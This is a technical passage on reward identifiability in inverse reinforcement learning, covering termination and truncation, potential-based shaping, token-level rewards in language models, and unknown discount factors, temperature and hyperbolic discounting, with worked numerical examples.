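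An episode can end in three ways. With a fixed horizon, the agent stops after T decisions and collects the terminal reward. With a terminal state, the episode ends as soon as the agent enters that state, possibly well before time T. With an imposed time limit, an experimenter stops the episode although the agent's task would otherwise have continued. *Handling Time Limits*, from the guide to the reinforcement learning interface Gymnasium, calls the third kind of ending "truncation" and the other two "termination". Before version 0.26, OpenAI's Gym used a single signal for all three, so older records may not show which kind occurred.

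### Why the potential is zero at a terminal state

Let e be a terminal state. The agent takes no actions and receives no rewards there, so any reward for reaching a goal must belong to the action that leads to it. The soft value V_t(e) is therefore zero at every time t, whatever the reward function. The potential is the difference between the soft values of two rewards, so h_t(e) = 0 for every t. A known terminal reward, by contrast, guarantees that the potential is zero only at time T.

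If the running reward may change at every step, this condition does not narrow the set of rewards much, because the potential still has one free value for each reachable pair where the agent has a decision to make. The condition narrows the set more when the reward is the same at every step, as a small example shows.

An agent makes at most two decisions, each between waiting and exiting, and exiting ends the episode. All rewards are zero, including the terminal reward for not having exited after two decisions, and λ = γ = 1. At t = 1 both actions are worth zero, so the agent exits with probability 1/2 and its soft value is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At t = 0 exiting is worth zero and waiting is worth 0.69, so it exits with probability 1/3. Waiting is worth more only because a second decision brings another entropy bonus.

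The agent's behavior therefore depends on how one models the terminal state. Programmers sometimes represent the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward. If the agent still had two actions in that state, neither with any effect, it would receive an entropy bonus of log 2 there as well, and its probability of exiting at t = 0 would rise to 1/2. To represent a real ending, the state must offer only one action.

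### The leftover term

Researchers who use shaping to train agents have found the same condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, follows Ng and co-authors' sign convention, in which the potential Φ is -h. The leftover term that can affect the agent's choices is then γ^N Φ(s_N), where s_N is the state in which the episode ends after N steps. Grześ gives an example in which one action leads to goal g_1, which has a reward of 0, and another leads to goal g_2, which has a reward of 100. The potential is 1000 at g_1, 10 at g_2 and zero in the state where the agent chooses. With shaping, the agent gets 1000γ for entering g_1 and 100 + 10γ for entering g_2, so it prefers g_1 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. A soft-optimal agent has no such threshold, because any difference between the two leftover terms changes its action probabilities.

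Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final move. This does not solve the problem, because the leftover term then depends on the potential of the state before the goal. The 2017 paper instead sets Φ(s_N) to zero wherever an episode stops. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it, since shaping also works with potentials that change over time. Grześ points out that Ng and co-authors required the shaping rewards in goal states to be zero when γ = 1, but did not consider the potential of those states, which affects the reward for the move into them.

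Grześ describes an apparent exception. If γ = 1 and every episode ends in a goal, all goals can have the same potential C, which need not be zero. The expected leftover term is the sum of each goal's potential times the probability of ending there. These probabilities add up to one, so the term equals C under every policy. This shaping is equivalent to using zero potential at the goals, because with γ = 1, subtracting C from every state's potential leaves the shaping rewards unchanged. With γ below 1, the leftover γ^N C depends on how long the episode lasts, so a positive C gives the agent a reason to finish early.

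In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco and colleagues ask when one can ignore the leftover term. They first prove that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal within H steps, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal in time. If the agent receives a reward r on reaching the goal after N steps, the return is γ^{N-1}r, and the leftover is γ^N times the goal's potential. Both terms are larger when the agent arrives sooner, provided the potential is positive.

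The theorem is stated for any bounded potential, but the proof assumes that the potential is highest at the goal. This assumption is needed. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of zero, while a neighbouring cell has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps, an agent that stands in that cell when time runs out gains 0.99^50 × 10 = 6.05, which is more than it could get for reaching the goal.

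For other tasks, Canonaco and colleagues give a horizon that is long enough to preserve the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the potential lies between 0 and M, and the best policy's expected return exceeds the second best's by D, then it is enough that

γ^H (M + R/(1-γ)) < D.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and M = 100, this requires 528 steps if D = 1 and 757 steps if D = 0.1.

These results are useful for training an agent to find the best policy, but an observer inferring rewards from a soft-optimal agent needs more than the ranking of policies to be preserved. In the goal task, an uncorrected potential has the same effect as raising the prize by γ times the goal's potential. This does not change the ranking of policies that reach the goal, but it makes a soft-optimal agent hurry more, so the two rewards are not in the same equivalence class.

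### When the agent controls the length of the episode

In the wait/exit example, subtracting 1 from every action's reward lowers the soft value at t = 1 from 0.69 to -0.31. At t = 0, exiting is then worth -1 and waiting is worth -1.31, so the agent exits with probability 0.576 instead of 1/3.

To compare this with a fixed horizon, suppose an agent that exits at t = 0 must still take one more step, which has only one available action and gives the same constant as the other steps. The agent then receives this constant on two steps in every episode.

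| Constant added to every action | Probability of exit at t = 0 if exiting ends the episode | The same if the agent must take two steps anyway |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| -0.69 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| -1 | 0.576 | 0.333 |

On the fixed horizon, the potential for a change of -1 is minus the number of decisions left. To have the same effect when exiting ends the episode, this potential would have to be -1 after an exit at t = 0, but it must be zero because the episode is over.

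An observer can therefore recover the level of the reward as well as the differences between rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the running reward does not change over time and that the terminal reward is zero. At t = 1 the agent waits or exits with equal probability, so both actions have the same reward x. The agent's soft value at t = 1 is x + log 2, which is also the log odds of waiting at t = 0. If the agent exits at t = 0 with probability 1/3, the log odds are log 2 and x = 0. If it exits with probability 0.576, they are -0.31 and x = -1.

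The same reasoning applies to any environment with terminal states. A time-homogeneous bonus is invisible only if the agent cannot influence the expected bonus at any later step. A constant bonus stops when the episode ends, so it is invisible only if the agent cannot influence the chance that the episode is still running 1, ..., T-1 steps later. For instance, if a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step whatever its operator does, the constant is invisible. Other bonuses can also be invisible, such as one for a state that every episode passes through exactly once.

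Even when the agent controls the episode's length, the observer needs to know what reward the agent receives if time runs out. Suppose that exiting gives a reward of k, waiting gives nothing, and an agent that has not exited after two decisions also receives k. The agent then receives k once in every episode, so it behaves as it would if all rewards were zero. An observer who does not know the terminal reward therefore cannot detect a reward given once per episode, though they could detect one given at every step.

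The inferred level of the reward also depends on what we assume about why the agent randomizes. In the economists' model, where private shocks replace the entropy bonus, changing the average shock doesn't affect the agent's choices when the horizon is fixed. When the agent can exit early, the change acts like a constant added to every reward. Standard Gumbel shocks have a mean of 0.58, and under them an agent whose rewards are all zero would exit at t = 0 with probability 0.22. An observer who assumed that the shocks averaged zero would infer a reward of 0.58 per decision, and the choices alone can't show which is true.

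Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about training. With no time limit and γ below 1, adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ-1). If an episode can end, the potential must be zero at the end, so the amount added to the final reward must be c/(1-γ) instead of c. This is the discounted sum of c over the final move and all the steps that would have followed it. With γ = 0.99 and c = -1, it is -100. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work by Sun and co-authors on constant reward shifts left out this correction, without which a shift can change the best policy. In the wait/exit example, the correction is to subtract 2 from the reward for exiting at t = 0 and 1 from the reward for every other action.

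The correction can make learning harder, because a large penalty on every final move may steer a learner away from all terminal states, including the goal, during early exploration. Müller and Kudenko therefore expect shifting the potential to be less useful when episodes are short or when the differences between terminal states matter.

Software for inverse reinforcement learning can also get the constant wrong. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test problems, includes two tasks that test for this error. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the horizon ends, or it can move to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and -1 in the other, so it should leave. To pass both tests, an algorithm must learn the sign of the rewards as well as that they are all equal. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards positive or negative rewards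 will pass one test and fail the other.

This is one reason to be careful with benchmarks whose episodes vary in length. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning rewards and behaviour from demonstrations, warns users against them. Its examples are MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and CartPole, where it ends when a balanced pole falls. An algorithm that learned only a constant positive reward would do well at CartPole, because an agent trained on it would try to keep the episode going. A constant negative reward would give an agent a reason to reach the top in MountainCar. Good performance on either task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

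### Time limits the agent may not know about

When an experimenter cuts episodes off, the right value to assign to the final state depends on what the agent expected. Suppose that waiting gives a reward of -1, exiting gives a reward of 0, and λ = γ = 1. An agent with no deadline has a soft value V satisfying V = log(1 + exp(V - 1)), so V = 0.46, and it exits with probability 0.632 at every decision. An agent that knows it has only two decisions exits with probability 0.665 at t = 0 and 0.731 at t = 1.

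If the experimenter stops every episode after two decisions and the agent knows this, the cutoff is a true ending, and an observer who sets the value after it to zero will recover the correct rewards. If the agent doesn't know, it still expects a future worth 0.46 whenever it waits. An observer who sets this value to zero and assumes that the rewards do not change over time will correctly infer a reward of −1 for waiting, but will infer a reward of −0.46 for exiting, when the true reward is 0. Without the future value, the observer can explain how often the agent waits only by inferring a lower reward for exiting.

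The inferred rewards are the logarithms of the agent's choice probabilities. They fit perfectly, and collecting data with a longer time limit would not reveal the mistake, because these rewards produce the same policy for every horizon.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the agent ignored a deadline when it actually knew about it. No reward that stays the same over time makes an agent without a deadline exit with probability 0.665 at one decision and 0.731 at the next. But an observer with little data might attribute the difference to chance and pool the two decisions, which gives an exit probability of 0.682. If the observer knows that the reward for exiting is 0, they would then infer that the reward for waiting is −1.14, when it is actually −1.

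An agent may also know that there is a time limit without being able to observe how much time is left. According to Gymnasium's guide, if the time limit is part of the task, the agent's observations must include the remaining time, because otherwise the observed state omits information that matters for the future. An agent that can't observe the remaining time has to use the same action probabilities in a given state at every step. These probabilities are generally a compromise that matches neither the soft-optimal policy for the deadline nor the one for an endless task, so applying the inversion formula under either assumption would give misleading rewards.

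An observer who doesn't know how far ahead the agent was planning could try to estimate the horizon. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) recommend learning the horizon together with the reward, and use cross-validation to do so. Their main reason is that, with limited data, the choice of horizon reduces overfitting by limiting how complex the inferred policies can be. In this setting, however, a good fit to held-out choices would not show that the inferred ending is right, since a wrong one can fit just as well.

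### Token-level rewards in language models

In text generation, the model can reach a terminal state early by producing the end token. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Transitions are deterministic because each new token is added to the text. Since the text only grows, the model never returns to an earlier state, and a potential that depends on the text can also vary with time.

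Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied soft-optimal control to this setting. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. If π_ref is the reference model and s' is the text after adding token a, the trained model satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = f(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).

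This is the inversion formula with the reference policy included. Summing the left side over a complete response gives the response's total reward minus V(prompt), because V is zero after the end token. As in any deterministic environment with one starting state, shaping cannot change how two responses to the same prompt compare.

Direct preference optimization trains a language model directly on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It assumes that the log odds of a preference equal the difference between the two responses' total rewards. V(prompt) cancels from this difference, so the method needs only the log-probability ratios. The original derivation treated a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the method also works token by token and can represent any token-level reward up to a potential.

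The policy still does not determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens. Suppose a response consists of one token, X or Y, followed by the end token. The reference model chooses X and Y with equal probability, λ = 1, and the total reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y. The trained model then chooses X with probability 0.731. The log-ratio is 0.38 for X, -0.62 for Y, and zero for the end token, because both models must produce it next. These ratios are the same whether the model receives the reward of 1 for writing X or for finishing a response that contains X.

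This affects how to interpret displays of token-level rewards. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios differed noticeably at the false details and were similar elsewhere. The researchers present this as qualitative evidence that the model can assign credit to individual tokens. A log-ratio shows where the expected outcome of the response changed, which helps find errors, but it does not show that the people who compared whole summaries attached a separate reward to that token.

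In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) give an exact one-to-one correspondence, for λ = 1, between token rewards and a language model's logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The reward for the end token is its logit. The reward for any other token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next step. Computing logits from rewards requires working backward from the end of every possible response, but computing rewards from logits does not. They also set a maximum length, at which the model must produce the end token, so their model has a fixed horizon as well as a terminal state.

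Different logits can give the same probabilities, so the model's behaviour does not determine a unique reward, even though rewards correspond one-to-one with logits. Adding 5 to every next-token logit after some partial text leaves the behaviour unchanged, but it lowers the inferred reward for that text's last token by 5 and raises the reward for whichever token comes next by 5. Rafailov and colleagues identify this arbitrary shift with the potential.

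In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the logits of ordinary language models to score text. They call the result an endogenous reward and state that it cannot recover the true reward for each token. Their guarantee covers comparisons between responses. If a model's log-probabilities are within ε of those of a soft-optimal writer, its predicted preference probabilities are off by at most λHε/2, where H is the length of the response. For responses of 500 tokens with λ = 1, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.004. The guarantee also assumes that the writers of the training text were soft-optimal for the reward of interest. Without that assumption, a high score may only mean that a response is typical of the training text.

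*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and argues that the reward recovered from the logits is the unique smallest one that fits the data. The class does have a unique smallest reward when size is measured by the sum of squares, but the logits need not produce it. Two models with the same probabilities but different shifts in their logits would give different rewards, and at most one of these could be the smallest. The recovered reward is unique only because a particular set of logits was picked.

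If a program computes the reward for the end token by running the model one step further, it will subtract the log-sum of the logits the model produces after the end. These logits are usually meaningless and can differ between responses, which gives the leftover term that Grześ described. Setting the value after the end token to zero avoids this. If a token limit cuts off a response and the model does not account for that limit, the log-ratios add up to the reward so far plus V of the unfinished text, minus V(prompt). Comparing this sum with that of a finished response would give the unfinished one credit for an ending it never reached.

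### Rewards and the length of a response

A language model controls how long its responses are, so adding 5 to the reward for every token encourages it to write more. Adding 5 to the score of every complete response has no effect. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) encountered the opposite bias, toward short responses, when they fine-tuned models on examples of good responses and then used the models' log-probabilities as rewards for further training. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total.

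Choosing a different reward from the equivalence class would not solve this. Under every reward in the class, a response's total reward equals its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so all of them favour the same responses. The wait/exit example suggests why these rewards penalize length. An agent with an entropy bonus and no rewards tends to keep going, because each further decision brings another bonus. With 50,000 possible tokens, the bonus can reach log 50,000 = 10.8 per token. If real writers stop after a few hundred tokens, the model can fit this only with a substantial penalty on each token.

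Li, Vu and colleagues instead subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. In effect, this replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the checkpoint. An agent with no rewards would then write exactly as the checkpoint does, so explaining responses of normal length no longer requires a negative reward for each token. Their method improved on plain fine-tuning for four models and four sets of test prompts. In one example, they changed "1.2" to "2.2" in the solution to a problem about overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

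The reward still depends on length after the subtraction. In responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, the average log-ratio at each step is zero or positive, so longer responses tend to have higher totals. Searching for responses with high probability under a model can also increase length. When Rafailov and colleagues kept five candidate continuations at each step instead of one, their model's summaries won 10 to 15% more comparisons. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often.

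*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related problem with open-ended writing. A token's log-probability is at most zero, and it reaches zero only if the model is certain of the token. Training with log-probability as the reward therefore pushes a model towards text in which the next word is obvious. The paper's correction compares a model fine-tuned for the task with a general one and adjusts the result according to each token's probability.

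Li, Xu and colleagues found that their endogenous reward could outperform reward models trained on human preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that rewards computed from a model's probabilities tend to generalize worse than rewards from a separate output layer added to the same kind of model, especially to text unlike the training data. This happens even when both have the same training data and objective. The potential cannot explain this gap, because it cancels when one compares complete responses to the same prompt.

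## Dynamics, discounting and temperature that change or are unknown

In every example so far, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature were the same at each decision, and the observer knew all three. Often they change. Roads ice over in winter, and tired people choose more erratically. If the observer knows how conditions change, the inversion formula only needs more subscripts:

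f_t(s,a) = λ_t log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) - γ_t E_t[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a].

Here E_t averages over next states using the transition probabilities at time t, and γ_t is the discount factor between t and t+1. The backward proof still works because it handles one step at a time. If the running reward may also change at every step and the terminal reward is known, T|S| values remain free. Changes in the transition probabilities or discount factor become informative about the reward when the reward itself stays the same over time.

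### What changing dynamics reveal

With constant dynamics and an unknown terminal reward, an observer who assumes a time-homogeneous reward can always shape it with a static potential h. If the dynamics change over time, the shaping term h(s) - γE_t[h(s') | s,a] also changes with t unless, for every state and action, E_t[h(s') | s,a] is the same at every step. A constant h always meets this condition.

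The A/B agent with a prize of 1 for ending in B shows the effect. An observer who wrongly assumed a terminal reward of zero inferred a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and a penalty of 1 for moving back, and this reward fitted the agent's policy for every deadline. Now suppose the agent makes three decisions, with λ = γ = 1, and the floor is slippery at t = 0, so the agent's first move reaches the state it aims for with probability 0.8 and the other state with probability 0.2.

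| Time | Chance of reaching the intended state | Actual probability of aiming for B | Probability under the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| t = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| t = 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Under the wrong reward, aiming for B yields 1 more than aiming for A, but being in B is worth 1 less afterwards. These differences cancel on a dry floor. On the slippery floor, aiming for B raises the chance of being there by only 0.6, so the expected later loss is only 0.6. The agent should therefore prefer aiming for B by 0.4, but it does not.

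The observer can also find the right reward. Let x be how much more reward aiming for B gives than aiming for A, and let y be how much more being in B is worth than being in A. Each has the same value at t = 0 and t = 1, because the agent chooses with the same probabilities in both states. Indifference at t = 1 means x + y = 0, and indifference at t = 0 means x + 0.6y = 0, so both are zero. The preference for B at the last decision must then come from a terminal reward that is 1 higher in B. Because the dynamics change, the observer doesn't need to know the terminal reward in advance and can infer it up to a constant.

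The timing of the change matters. If the floor were slippery only at t = 2, the observer could raise x by any amount c, lower y by c, and lower the prize by c/0.6 without affecting the fit. The potential that does this varies over time, since its final value differs from its earlier values. The full test must therefore check whether any time-indexed potential gives the same shaping term at every step, which means solving a system of linear equations.

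A smaller change in the dynamics also amplifies errors more. In this example, an error in the log odds at t = 0 produces an error in y that is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as large. If the floor were dry enough that moves succeeded 99% of the time, the factor would be 50.

This argument assumes that the reward depends on the choice and not on its outcome. Suppose instead that the agent gained 1 each time it arrived in B from A and lost 1 each time it arrived in A from B. The expected reward for each choice would then change with the floor, and this reward would fit all three rows of the table. This is potential shaping based on the actual next state, which works under any dynamics. Changing the dynamics can rule out a potential only if the observer has reason to think that f(s,a) stays fixed.

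### Two environments, one reward

An observer can get similar information from two agents who share a reward but live in different environments. Cao and colleagues analyse this on an infinite horizon, where a single policy leaves one free value per state. They call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) - γE[w(s') | s,a] = w̃(s) - γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s') | s,a] for every s and a

has no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. The two sides are the shaping terms available in the two environments. If no change to the reward other than a constant is a shaping term in both, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Their Theorem 2 states this for agents with known discount factors and temperature.

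For the A/B agent, the equation can be solved by hand. Let κ be the amount by which aiming for B raises the probability of arriving there, which is 1 on the dry floor and 0.6 on the slippery one. A potential that is higher by D in B raises the rewards in B by D relative to those in A, and lowers the reward for aiming for B by γκD relative to aiming for A. The two shaping terms match only if D and γκD are each the same in both environments, so the pair is value-distinguishing exactly when γκ differs. Changing γ or κ alone is enough, but changes to both can cancel. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 whose moves succeed 80% of the time and one with γ = 0.6 whose moves succeed 95% of the time both have γκ = 0.54, so observing the second adds no information to what the first revealed.

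Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this definition into a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrices I - γ_1T_a^1 and I - γ_2T_a^2 side by side, where T_a^i contains the transition probabilities for a in environment i. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| - 1. With three agents, the analogous matrix must have rank 3|S| - 1.

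In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two pairs of agents in a grid of 100 cells also met the rank condition. In one pair, the first agent moved at random 40% of the time and the second 20%, and in the other, the agents had different discount factors. For agents that differ only in their discount factors, the condition reduces to one from the earlier discussion of state-only rewards, namely that the common kernel of the differences between the actions' transition matrices contains only the constants.

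Because small errors can change a matrix's rank, Rolland and colleagues also give a test for estimated transition probabilities. If each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor to pass. For four actions and γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot influence. A bonus for sunny days affects no choice in any climate, so no collection of agents can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any such exogenous variable and illustrate it with a model of a firm that invests while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, so the required rank is 799, but the actual rank was 552. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of output,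 remaining capital and investment removed the ambiguity, including the constant.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that one agent in a changing environment could replace several agents. The slippery-floor example has such an agent, but it knows in advance when the floor will dry. An agent that treats each new condition as permanent expects a different future value, so the observer would have to use the formula for separate environments rather than the one with time subscripts.

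### Unknown temperature

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature λ. Multiplying the running reward, the terminal reward and λ by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't tell whether erratic choices come from weak preferences or a high temperature. An observer who sets λ = 1 recovers the rewards divided by the true temperature, up to the usual potentials.

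One known payoff difference can fix the scale. In the slippery-floor example, an observer who did not know the temperature would learn only that the prize for ending in B equals λ. If the observer also knows that the prize is $50, then λ must be $50. Knowing that a terminal reward is zero can't fix the scale, because zero stays zero at any scale.

The reward is less identifiable if the temperature is unknown and can differ at each step. If the reward may also change over time, each unknown λ_t adds one dimension to the set of rewards that fit the policy, unless the agent chooses uniformly among its actions in every state at that step. If the reward is constant over time, an observer can no longer tell whether the agent's choices became less uniform because more was at stake or because the temperature fell.

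For the worker with three decisions, a constant reward and a known terminal reward of zero previously implied that trained jobs pay 1 more than ordinary work. If the temperature is 1 at her last decision but has unknown values λ_0 and λ_1 at her first two, the same choice probabilities imply a pay difference of 0.62 + 0.38λ_1. If λ_1 is 2, for example, trained jobs pay 1.38 more, and her first decision fits with λ_0 = 1.47. Every positive λ_1 has a positive λ_0 that fits, so assuming a constant reward now shows only that the pay difference is above 0.62.

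### Unknown discount factor

The inversion formula produces a reward for any discount factor γ, so without restrictions on the reward, the observer can learn nothing about γ from choices. Many economists set γ to a plausible value such as 0.95. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* examines a common alternative, which is to assume that two situations with different futures have the same immediate payoff. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

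In one of its examples, taken from work by Rossi, drivers collect points when they buy petrol and can exchange them for a reward once they have enough. Until then, the points should not affect the immediate benefit of filling the tank. If drivers buy more often as they get closer to the reward, that is evidence of how much they discount it.

One such comparison can be consistent with more than one discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions in which both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit the choices exactly, each with its own payoffs. This can happen because the future affects choice through γ times a difference in future value, and that difference itself depends on γ. A low discount factor with a large difference can therefore have the same effect as a high one with a small difference. More data on the same choices would not tell the two apart. Economists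 call such a parameter "identified up to a finite set", meaning that the observer can narrow it to a finite list of values but can't tell which is correct. On an infinite horizon, the list is finite once values very close to 1 are excluded.

A finite horizon limits the number of possible values of γ. Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 3 compares two situations that may occur at different times, and assumes that the observer knows the payoff of a reference action and sees the agent's choices up to the last decision. The comparison then gives a polynomial equation in γ whose degree is the number of decisions remaining after the earlier situation. Unless the equation is trivially satisfied, it has at most that many solutions. If payoffs are constant over time, the two situations can be the same action at two different times.

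The worker's choices show how this works. Suppose the observer knows that her terminal reward is zero and λ = 1, and that payoffs are constant, but not γ or the extra pay P in the trained jobs. Her last decision shows that training pays 1 less than ordinary work. Her other two decisions give

γ(P + 0.38) = 1.38 and γ(P + 1.17) = 2.17,

where the left sides are the discounted benefits of being trained one step later. Subtracting gives 0.79γ = 0.79, so γ = 1 and P = 1. With only the last two decisions, the observer would have just the first equation, which γ = 0.5 and P = 2.38 satisfy equally well.

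The inferred γ depends on the reference payoffs. An observer who set the pay in both ordinary and trained jobs to zero would have P = 0 and infer γ = 3.63 from the first equation and 1.85 from the second. Here the contradiction reveals the mistake, but with only one equation and a less extreme case, the mistake could go unnoticed.

Adding restrictions usually reduces the number of possible discount factors. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, 0.17 and 0.90 satisfy one restriction and 0.07 and 0.90 satisfy a second, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Sampling error can remove this agreement. In a simulated sample from the same model, the solutions were 0.25 and 0.68 for one restriction and 0.16 and 0.91 for the other. The closest pair was 0.25 and 0.16, far from the true value of 0.90. Abbring and Daljord therefore recommend estimating the whole set of possible discount factors rather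 than a single value.

### Agents whose preferences change with the date

A constant discount factor gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. Psychologists often find that people's choices fit a hyperbolic formula better, with weight d(t) = 1/(1+kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what an observer can infer about the rewards of such agents. The paper mainly covers bounded episodic environments, in which every path reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps. This keeps total rewards finite, even though hyperbolic weights sum to infinity over an unlimited number of steps.

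In their main example, a person can go home for a reward of 0 or buy a gym membership for a reward of -1. After buying it, the person can go home or exercise, which gives a reward of -16 and then 30 at the next step. With k = 1, the discount weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before the purchase, the full plan is worth -1 - 8 + 10 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth -16 + 15 = -1, so going home, which is worth 0, looks better.

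Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to deal with this reversal. A resolute agent keeps the preferences it had at the start. A naive agent makes the best plan by its current preferences and doesn't anticipate that they will change. A sophisticated agent anticipates its later choices and takes them as given. Skalse and Abate add randomness by applying softmax to the action values, but the future values include no entropy bonus, so these agents aren't quite soft-optimal. At a temperature of 1, they choose as follows.

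| Agent | Plan without randomness | Probability of buying | Probability of exercising after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buy and exercise | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Naive | Buy, then go home | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Sophisticated | Go home at once | 0.27 | 0.27 |

(The row for the resolute agent discounts the current reward from the starting date, as the definition of a resolute agent requires. Skalse and Abate's printed formula for its action values leaves out this weight, and with it left out the agent would usually go home.)

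For the sophisticated agent, they prove that two rewards give the same policy exactly when the rewards differ by "sophisticated potential shaping", meaning that in each state, the action values under the two rewards differ by the same amount for every action. The same holds for naive agents with naive action values. For any potential, they construct the new reward by working backward from the terminal state.

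The reward itself no longer has a simple shaping formula. Suppose we raise the reward after exercising from 30 to 42. To keep the choice after buying the same, the reward for exercising must fall from -16 to -22, because the extra 12 comes one step later and counts for half. If γ were a constant 1/2, no further change would be necessary. But when the naive agent decides whether to buy, it gives weights of 1/2 to exercising and 1/3 to the reward after it. The plan's value therefore rises by -3 + 4 = 1, and the cost of membership must rise from 1 to 2 to offset this. The sophisticated agent expects to go home after buying, so its membership cost stays at 1. Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends on what the agent believes it will do later.

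An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is naive or sophisticated, because the backward construction gives a reward for any choice probabilities under either model. Only restrictions on the reward can separate the two. A wrong guess matters because, as Skalse and Abate show, the reward is too ambiguous in nearly all bounded episodic environments to predict behaviour under another discount function that gives the next step a different weight.

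Skalse and Abate leave the resolute case open. The agent's action values depend on time but the reward in their setting does not, so some potentials correspond to no reward. If the running reward may change with time, every potential corresponds to one. A resolute agent with an entropy bonus is a soft-optimal agent whose discount factor is γ_t = d(t+1)/d(t), or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on when k = 1, so the generalized inversion applies directly. If the reward is constant, the changing discount factor helps identify it. In the A/B example with three decisions, γκ differs between t = 0 and t = 1 on a dry floor, so an observer who knows k can recover the reward without knowing the prize at the end.

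### Assuming a shorter horizon than the agent's

A wrong discount factor produces a wrong reward, yet it can help an observer who has little data. Xu and colleagues showed this with agents that always took the best action and had a discount factor of 0.99. They used four tasks and generated ten environments for each. Two tasks were grids of 100 and 225 cells with rewards at a few goals, and in the other two the reward depended on nearby objects.

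They tried 20 discount factors drawn at random between 0 and 0.99, fitted a reward to 80% of the recorded choices with each one, and kept the one whose policy best matched the remaining 20%. They counted the states in which the resulting policy's action differed from the agent's. In all four tasks and at every amount of data, the best discount factor was below 0.99. With little data, errors fell as the discount factor rose, reached a minimum and then climbed sharply. Results were similar for a second algorithm, for which they varied the number of planning steps instead. Choosing by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing with access to the right answers.

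The errors climb because of overfitting: with a long assumed horizon, many different distant goals can explain the same few choices, and they disagree about what the agent would do elsewhere. If R is the largest possible reward, N the number of recorded choices, γ̂ the assumed discount factor and |Π| the number of policies it allows, their bound on the loss in value is, with probability at least 1 - δ,

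2R/(1-γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R(0.99 - γ̂)/(0.01(1-γ̂)).

The first term grows with γ̂ and shrinks with more data, while the second bounds the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. The bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because at γ̂ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90R, and no policy could lose more than 100R.

The argument also needs a restriction on the reward. Xu and colleagues state that only one policy is possible when γ̂ = 0, but this is true only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. If rewards are unrestricted, the myopic reward λ log π fits any soft-optimal policy at any horizon, so assuming a short horizon rules out no policies. They also measure success by agreement with the agent's actions, not with its reward. An observer who assumed that the worker ignored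 the future could copy her choices well from a small sample and still conclude that she was paid to train.

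## Computing the set of rewards and choosing one from it

In the small examples so far, an observer could find every fitting reward by hand. A five-by-five grid with four actions has 100 unknown reward values, and an agent that makes 15 decisions adds 375 unknown soft values. A computer can still find the whole set, because the inversion formula is linear in the reward values and the soft values. When the set contains more than one reward, deciding which to report is harder than computing the set.

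### Rewards and soft values in one linear system

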